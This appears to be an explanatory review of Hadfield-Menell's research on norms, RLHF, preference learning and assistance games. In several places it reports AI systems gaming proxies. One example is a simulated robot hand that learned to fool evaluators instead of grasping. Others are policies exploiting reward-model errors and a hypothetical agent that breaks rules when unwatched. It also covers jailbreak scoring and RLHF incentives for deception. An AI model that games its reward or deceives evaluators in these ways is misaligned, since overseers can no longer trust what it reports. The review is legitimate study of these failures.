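| Stable group | 0.6 | 30:20 | More collapses as signalling gets dearer |
| Confidence falls, enforcement doesn't | 0.6 | 1.2:0.8 | More groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
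| Confidence and enforcement both fall | 0.4 | 1.2:0.8 | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

In a stable group, silly rules burden members without helping them, but they become useful when a shock makes members less certain how many others punish violations. Before the shock, meeting one non-punisher lowers a member's estimate of the share of punishers only from 0.60 to 0.59. After it, the same meeting lowers the estimate to 0.40, so members may abandon a group that still works. Silly rules that are easy to follow quickly supply the evidence to correct this mistake. About 75 per cent of the groups in which nine in ten meetings involved silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Any groups with few silly rules that survived lost most of their members first. If enforcement really has fallen, members can expect to do better by leaving, so Hadfield-Menell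 and colleagues count a quick collapse as successful adaptation.

They draw two lessons for machines. Silly rules can vary between communities for no reason, so a machine should expect dress codes to differ more than rules against speeding. And when obeying every rule would be very burdensome, it should compromise on the silly ones first. They also ask what happens if large numbers of machines, such as self-driving cars, ignore silly rules. People might then lose some of their evidence that enforcement still works. The simulation can't settle this, and it provides little evidence about learning norms, because the agents in it know every rule from the start and never have to learn how to punish.

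### Learning to punish

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the agents learn to punish from scratch. The final version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, appeared in the journal PNAS in January 2022.

The team trained neural networks in populations of twelve. Eight at a time moved around a small two-dimensional world, collecting berries worth 4 points each. One colour of berry was poisonous. Eating one reduced the value of an agent's later berries to 1 point each, but only after a hundred steps. By then the agent had eaten many others, so it was hard to tell which berry had caused the drop. Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the agent firing it and 35 from the target.

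Some populations had no rules. In others, the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one was marked by a colour change that the others could see but it could not. Any agent that hit a marked one with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. A third set of populations had the same taboo plus another on a harmless berry. Köster and colleagues compare the system to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could declare an act unlawful but citizens had to enforce the law.

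The agents learned to avoid the poison only when they had rules. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to eat fewer taboo berries. The silly rule helped because it gave them more offenders to practise chasing, which takes the same skill whatever the offence. Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, although twice as many forbidden berries grew around them.

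Each successful punishment lowers the group's total reward by 20 points, so adding the silly rule could easily have left the group worse off. The team trained 15 populations under each set of rules and divided the training into ten periods. Total reward was significantly higher with the silly rule only in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, so the gain was temporary. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

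Populations that punished more in early training also spent less time poisoned later. The correlation between early punishing and later poison-eating was −0.86 with one taboo and −0.46 with two, though the second was not statistically significant. Because agents in a group affect one another, the researchers also tested single agents in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one marked player. Agents trained with the silly rule punished the marked player more readily and avoided the poison more. In the 2020 version, the silly rule tended to help more when there were more players, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison worked, but none of these trends was steady.

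These experiments are good evidence that machines can learn by trial and error to enforce and obey a classification that someone gives them. The researchers chose the taboos, coloured the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. Köster and colleagues call this a clear limitation, since no norm emerged by itself.

### Competence and compliance

In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell ask what a machine would need in a real community. The essay is a research agenda and reports no new experiments. Its main case is an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer, with instructions to consider price, quality and reliability. The agent then meets situations like these:

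- A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election.
- A supplier has won a small-claims judgment against the retailer, and wants its money before it delivers again.
- A new supplier's salesperson sends emails that disparage a racial group, or a political party.
- A supplier with a record of late deliveries offers a lower price, or a false report to a regulator about the retailer's competitor, or a payment to the agent's own crypto wallet.

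The instructions cover little of this beyond the lower price. Norms could fill the gap, much as implied terms do for the mover, but norms are incomplete too. One community might consider the salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business, while another might want the retailer to reject a supplier over racial remarks but not over party politics.

The authors want agents to have normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviour and adjust. In their formal version, an agent enters a community without knowing which actions its members classify as punishable, how they respond to violations or how they normally behave. It has beliefs about all of these and updates them from feedback. Its reward combines ordinary payoffs with the sanctions it can expect. The agent is competent to within ε if its expected reward, over a given distribution of possible communities,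 is within ε of what an agent that already knew the norms would get. Even the best learner can't always achieve a small ε, because sometimes the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be sanctioned.

A competent agent may still break the rules. In a hypothetical example, an agent gains 1 point each time it breaks a rule, and the community notices one breach in twenty and imposes a sanction of 10 points. The agent gains 1 point per breach and loses an average of 0.5 to sanctions, so a perfectly competent agent breaks the rule whenever it can.

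The paper therefore adds normative compliance, which means keeping to the community's classification even when a violation would probably go unpunished. It is measured by "sanction regret", the number of sanctionable actions an agent takes beyond those in the community's equilibrium behaviour, with later ones counting for less. If the agent in the example breaks the rule 100 times and other members never do, its regret before discounting is 100, although only about five breaches were sanctioned. The paper compares the measure to Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer who judges our conduct whether or not anyone else does.

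To train an agent on sanction regret, someone must know about the breaches that nobody punished. A researcher running a simulation knows about them, but in a real market, training can score only the behaviour people observe, which is the same problem *Norms at a Price* raised about penalties.

For unclear cases, the essay proposes Model Specification Institutions, classification institutions that machines can consult. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a specification and produce examples and reward models for training. An agent could also send a question during a task and get back either a human jury's ruling or a prediction of one. The institution would regularly check such predictions against real juries. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine who sits on these bodies.

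A retailers' trade association, for example, could set up such an institution and commit its members' agents to ignoring political pressure. This would probably settle how the agent should respond to the official's request. If the official instead accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent might need a further ruling, because it would matter whether a court had found against the supplier. A state-run service could confirm that the small-claims judgment was valid.

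The authors also want agents to help with enforcement, for instance by refusing to deal with firms that break the law. Otherwise, as machines replace people as trading partners, firms will have less to lose by breaking rules. There is still little evidence that such institutions would help machines. In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Hadfield (2025) described simulations in which agents could look to a shared authority. She thought learning the norms would be too hard without one, especially in a community with many silly rules.

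### What language models already know

The example of the robot and the vase is from 2016 and now looks dated. A language model given a description of the scene can infer that the robot should go round the vase. Such models learn a great deal of common sense from human writing, and further training makes them good at following the intention behind a request. Anthropic also gives its Claude models a written constitution and relies on their trained judgement to apply it to situations nobody listed. If all this works, the models have already learned the implied terms, and new institutions seem unnecessary.

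This objection is largely right for familiar norms. When an audience member suggested to Hadfield that RLHF could extract a person's understanding of shared norms, she agreed that people have such an understanding. But she replied that norms keep changing, as they did for mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic, so a machine that has learned them still needs to observe what people are doing. She also argued that a constitution means little without institutions that settle disputes over its general terms.

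The text a model learns from is always somewhat out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) gives the example of robots trained on children's stories, which may reflect parenting norms that have gone out of fashion. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated people whose personal assistants have a lagging picture of their values and pull them back towards it. In the simulation, strong, static alignment slowed people's adaptation to new conditions and could lock groups into old values. But the simulation assumes this pull, so it doesn't show how strongly real assistants exert it.

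A direct test of the objection needs norms that no model has read about. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) created such a test in October in *Reading the Room*, which Hadfield co-authored but Hadfield-Menell did not. They drew up 48 arbitrary norms for written messages, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, starting with the made-up word "gramblix" or replacing "and" with "drendal". Two AI agents that knew a norm debated difficult exam questions with a newcomer that didn't. If the newcomer's message broke the norm, the others replied only "No response." If it complied, they shared their reasoning, which improved the newcomer's answers. The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more over time.

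A newcomer given only a record of its last ten debates rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3. Running this version on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, didn't solve the problem. The researchers then added "normative modules", which use a language model to edit the newcomer's message to fit the community's norm. One module imitated the other agents' transcripts. Others first tried to state the rule, for example by comparing accepted messages with rejected ones.

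The modules helped unevenly. The simple imitator did best, following the norm about 61 per cent of the time. Across all modules, norms that required adding a symbol or fixed phrase were the easiest and were followed 61 per cent of the time, while those that required an exact count were followed only 17 per cent of the time. Some failures were therefore probably in carrying out a rule rather than in discovering it.

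Wynn and colleagues next gave individual community members habits that nobody enforced. The modules copied these too, and the modules that followed the real norm best also tended to copy the habits most. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's description of the rule also listed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", which were only habits.

Copying a habit is a reasonable precaution when it does no harm. In the more telling test, copying had a downside. The researchers limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and introduced habits that used up words, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the modules kept copying. With the strongest model, both accuracy and norm-following fell by over 50 per cent.

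That model was Gemma 4 31B. The other modules ran on GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3 8B, and the newcomer was the small Gemma-3 4B. None of these was close to the best models of late 2026, and Claude Sonnet took part only in the memory test. The paper claims that the gap isn't just a matter of scale, but its results leave this open. Modules using Gemma 4 31B followed norms 69 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 35 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. In the study, common sense learned from text did not enable these models to tell an enforced rule from a habit, but a frontier model with a similar module might succeed.

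### What if the norms are unjust?

A machine that learned to read a community's norms could learn cruel ones, because collective punishment can sustain a cruel rule as well as a kind or silly one, and the formal definition of competence applies to any of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions that the law once did not require businesses to serve customers of all races. In a town that punished shopkeepers for serving Black customers, a competent agent would have learned to turn those customers away, and a compliant one would have done so even when nobody was watching.

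Hadfield accepts that there are terrible values and terrible communities, but told her audience "that's the human problem". She considers it undemocratic for researchers to choose good values and install them in machines, and doesn't think the result would be stable. In a footnote, the essay conjectures that trying to make AI agents better than people at upholding democratic order is neither feasible nor desirable, but it leaves the full argument for elsewhere. The essay allows some room for dissent by calling for agents that distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake, and by limiting its proposal to democracies, where people can change the institutions that classify behaviour.

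This is a reasonable answer to who should decide, but it is less help to the people a norm harms while they wait for it to change. Under this approach, agents would follow changes in norms, but a change has to begin with someone who breaks the old rule. Norms often weaken because individuals quietly stop enforcing them, and a large population of agents that reliably punished every violation could make that harder.

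## What has his MIT group worked on, and does he still hold the early view?

Even if a language model has absorbed norms from text, its developers still shape its behaviour largely by asking people which of its answers are better. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has been a major subject for Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed its flaws, and Hadfield-Menell was the last of the paper's 32 authors.

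RLHF usually starts with a model that has already learned to produce text. It then has three steps:

1. People give feedback on samples of the model's output, most often by choosing the better of two answers.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score *r*, so that the scores predict people's choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model, called the policy, to produce answers that score highly. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from its starting behaviour.

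The second step usually assumes that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

P(*a* over *b*) = exp(*r*(*a*)) / [exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))]

When two answers have equal scores, people choose each half the time, and when one leads by 1, they choose it about 73 per cent of the time. The third step needs the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Without it, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

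RLHF saves designers from writing a reward function by hand, since people can often recognise good behaviour they couldn't have specified. But the reward model is still a proxy, and Casper and colleagues cite the 2020 theorem on incomplete proxies as a reason to expect that a policy will exploit the reward model's errors.

### Which flaws can better methods fix?

The survey sorts problems by the step in which they arise. It calls a problem tractable if better methods could deal with it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. These are some of its examples:

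| Step | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback | Evaluators are careless, biased or see too little | People misjudge difficult work and can be misled |
| Fitting the reward model | Testing a reward model is difficult and expensive | One reward function can't represent people who disagree |
| Training the policy | Users can trick the model, and its answers become less varied | A policy can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards |

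The paper acknowledges that the line between tractable problems and the rest is not sharp. In one tractable case, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of grasping the object. A second viewpoint would presumably have helped. By contrast, evaluators with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors.

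One fundamental problem is that a comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is. Suppose evaluators always value answer A at 1. They value answer B at 10 in 40 per cent of cases, but overlook its merits in the other 60 per cent and value it at 0. B's average value is 4, yet A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. By the formula above, the reward model scores A about 0.4 higher than B, and the policy learns to choose the worse answer. Numerical ratings would capture the difference, but people find them harder to give and use the scale inconsistently.

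Disagreement among evaluators causes another problem. In three studies that the survey cites, evaluators agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63 to 77 per cent of the time. Standard methods treat these disagreements as noise around a single correct answer, so the majority view prevails even if the minority has good reasons to differ.

Because of such problems, Casper and colleagues recommend several layers of protection that fail in different ways. Developers could train models against adversarial prompts, have outsiders audit them, and study their internal workings. The authors concede that independent layers may be hard to find, since many of RLHF's problems affect other machine learning methods too. They also want companies to disclose, to the public or to auditors:

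- how they chose and trained the evaluators, and what kind of feedback they collected;
- how the reward model handled disagreement;
- what adversarial testing of the reward model and policy found;
- which failures they expect, and how they will monitor and correct them after release.

### When people judge by different standards

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns when it combines feedback from people who disagree. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as who the evaluator is or which instructions they followed. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students who are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college,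 so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the money.

The paper proves that a reward model trained this way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's rank depends on the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

In an invented example, five people compare three answers to a question. Three of them value directness and rank the answers blunt, hedged, evasive. The other two value tact and rank them hedged, evasive, blunt.

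| Answer | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to hedged | Preferred to evasive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hedged | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Evasive | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The blunt answer would beat either of the others in a head-to-head vote, but the reward model scores the hedged answer highest. Without the evasive answer on the list, the blunt one would have come first. The three people who value directness could also put the blunt answer first by falsely claiming to like the hedged one least. The hedged answer's average would then fall to 40 per cent, and the blunt answer would lead with 60. The paper warns that evaluators of real chatbots may have a similar incentive to misreport their preferences.

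The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs. Pooling can be harmless. If hidden context spreads people's valuations in the same way for every answer, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. Otherwise, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't consider the average ideal either, because it can favour whoever has the most extreme preferences.

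In their method, the reward model gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that people are judging the answer by different standards, and collecting more data won't necessarily narrow it. They tried this on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and the method detected this hidden context without labels showing which were which. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined.

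They then tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model and training data | Prefers harmful answer | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
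| Standard, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional and cautious, combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution didn't reduce the jailbreak rate by itself. The improvement came from scoring each answer near the bottom of its distribution, at the first percentile, so that a helpful but harmful answer scored badly. Inverse reward design used similar caution in 2017 by having a robot choose the route with the best worst case. The jailbreak test measured how reward models scored ready-made answers, not how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

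### RLHF since 2023

Getting enough judgements to train on looks easier than it did in 2023, because AI models can supply many of them. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) had GPT-4.1 rank four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. When they also asked people to label answers, the main pattern was the same. Somebody still has to make sure that the AI judge is aligned, a deeper difficulty that Casper and colleagues had already pointed out.

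*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) noted that reward models often learn what merely accompanies people's approval instead of what causes it. Hahm and colleagues also found in their 2026 experiment that this problem persists. They trained a small language model so that, on certain prompts, its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. The judges preferred the better answers, and the reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality. About 19 per cent of the model's answers contained the word before RLHF, and nearly all did afterwards.

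The judge, GPT-4.1, chose the answer without the word "AI" 79 per cent of the time when it compared answers with similar content. The bias towards the word still got through because a comparison records which answer is better but not why, and because the answers being compared came from the model in training. The team also used reward models to pick the best of several answers, which amplified biases towards sexism, particular brands and self-preservation. The effect disappeared when biased and unbiased answers were equally good. Existing remedies didn't fully solve the problem without making the answers worse.

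The team deliberately built in the link between bias and quality, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise in ordinary models. It does show that RLHF can strengthen an existing link, even if every individual judgement is reasonable. Laidlaw and colleagues propose assistance games as an alternative to RLHF partly because they expect assistance games to remove RLHF's incentives for deceptive behaviour, which are a different flaw.

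### Contracts between machines

Hadfield-Menell's group has also used contracts to get AI agents to cooperate with one another. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), each agent pursues its own reward, so their interests conflict, as those of human contracting parties do. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between the agents depending on what they do. If all the agents accept, the contract applies for the rest of the game; otherwise, they play the original game.

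The paper illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each pair of numbers gives the first player's reward, then the second's. Under the contract, a player who defects pays the other 1.5.

| First player, second player | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Cooperate, defect | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

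Without the contract, each player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, so both get −2. The contract makes cooperating the better choice for each player, so both get −1 and have reason to sign.

The main theorem covers any game of this general kind in which the agents can see the full state of the world. If the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every stable outcome gives the agents the largest possible total reward. An outcome is stable if no agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone, at any point in the game. The proposer can keep the whole gain from the contract, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could demand a signing fee of almost 1, which would leave the other player barely above −2 and give the proposer nearly 0. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair. The guarantee can fail if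 more than one agent can propose contracts.

They tested the idea with two, four and eight learning agents in five games. In one called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no reward, so selfish agents neglect it. A contract can reward agents for each piece of waste they remove. Ordinary reinforcement learning with contracts worked in the simple games but struggled in Cleanup with four or eight agents. A modified method first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, so that they learned what each contract was worth, and then let them negotiate. In the three more complex games, this method almost always matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents. The exception was a two-agent game with so much space that the agents hardly competed.

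These contracts avoid the difficulties that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described in 2018. The researchers designed the terms by hand for each game, knowing what the agents needed to do, and an agent can't break a contract because the contract becomes part of its reward. The result shows that selfish learning agents can use good contracts, but not who would write them for a world that nobody fully understands.

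### What he kept and what he qualified

In describing his work, Hadfield-Menell has qualified his claims for assistance games without withdrawing the idea. He was already doing so as a doctoral student in 2018, when he told the Future of Life Institute that the off-switch guarantee holds only if the robot believes the person is perfectly rational, and that this isn't a fair assumption about real people. He still favoured robots deferring to people, because designers will probably never list everything they care about.

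He also thought a machine could be too deferential. Clippy, the paperclip assistant in Microsoft Word, always went away when told to, but it offered help so often that it became a joke. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from what people tweeted at it, and users of the forum 4chan deliberately radicalised it. He considered excessive deference a smaller danger than a machine that resists control, but he expected companies to respond when customers found it annoying.

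In the same interview he called misspecified objectives "a bug in the theory" of AI, which takes the objective as given. He told Imbue in 2021 that most of his research was about the channels people use to tell a machine what they want. He compared machine learning to a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. On this view, labelled examples are a way of stating an objective. His later work on human feedback fits that description, since it is about what gets lost when people state the objective through comparisons.

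By his 2021 AXRP interview, he regarded assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. In his dissertation that year, he kept the comparison with principals and agents but had reservations about how far it applies to machines. The 2023 survey of RLHF also recommends assistance games for analysis. It suggests modelling a question to the human as one of the machine's possible actions, so that researchers can study when asking is worthwhile and how evaluators' errors affect the result.

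He has since worked on one of the framework's main weaknesses, its fixed set of possible goals. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, lets the set of goals be unlimited and change over time. Its method extracts possible goals, in ordinary language, from a conversation with the user. It then has a language model simulate users with different intentions, and uses the responses to estimate how likely each goal is. The method would still miss a concern that never comes up as a possible goal.

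He and others now put more emphasis on groups and institutions when presenting his work. Schmidt Sciences, which made him a fellow in 2022, describes his subject as identifying behaviour that is consistent with the goals of another actor or group of actors. In 2024 he helped present a tutorial at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The slides, *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines* (Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, 2024), list him as the speaker for the introduction, which includes the line "Misalignment is caused by optimization".

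That introduction uses the 2020 theorem to raise the political question of who decides what to measure. Once a system has gained all it can by shifting resources among the things it measures, it can raise its score only by taking them from things it doesn't. People whose interests nobody measured therefore lose more as its score rises further. The slides give the example of an algorithm meant to find patients who needed extra care, which used predicted healthcare costs as a proxy for need. Black patients needed at least one more chronic condition than others before it recommended them. The slides then turn to incomplete contracts and the institutions that fill their gaps. The 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute develops the same approach.

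On his current web page, Hadfield-Menell says his aim is AI that respects what its users and society want and value. He lists three research areas: the internal workings of AI models, robust learning from human feedback, and the multi-agent and social structures needed to oversee AI.

The first of these is the furthest from his early papers, which treated the machine as a known procedure for maximising reward. Even the developers of a modern language model have to test it to discover its abilities. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in a paper listed by his Algorithmic Alignment Group, found that evaluators can test these abilities more rigorously if they tamper with the model itself, because prompts alone can miss an ability that the model still has but doesn't normally display.
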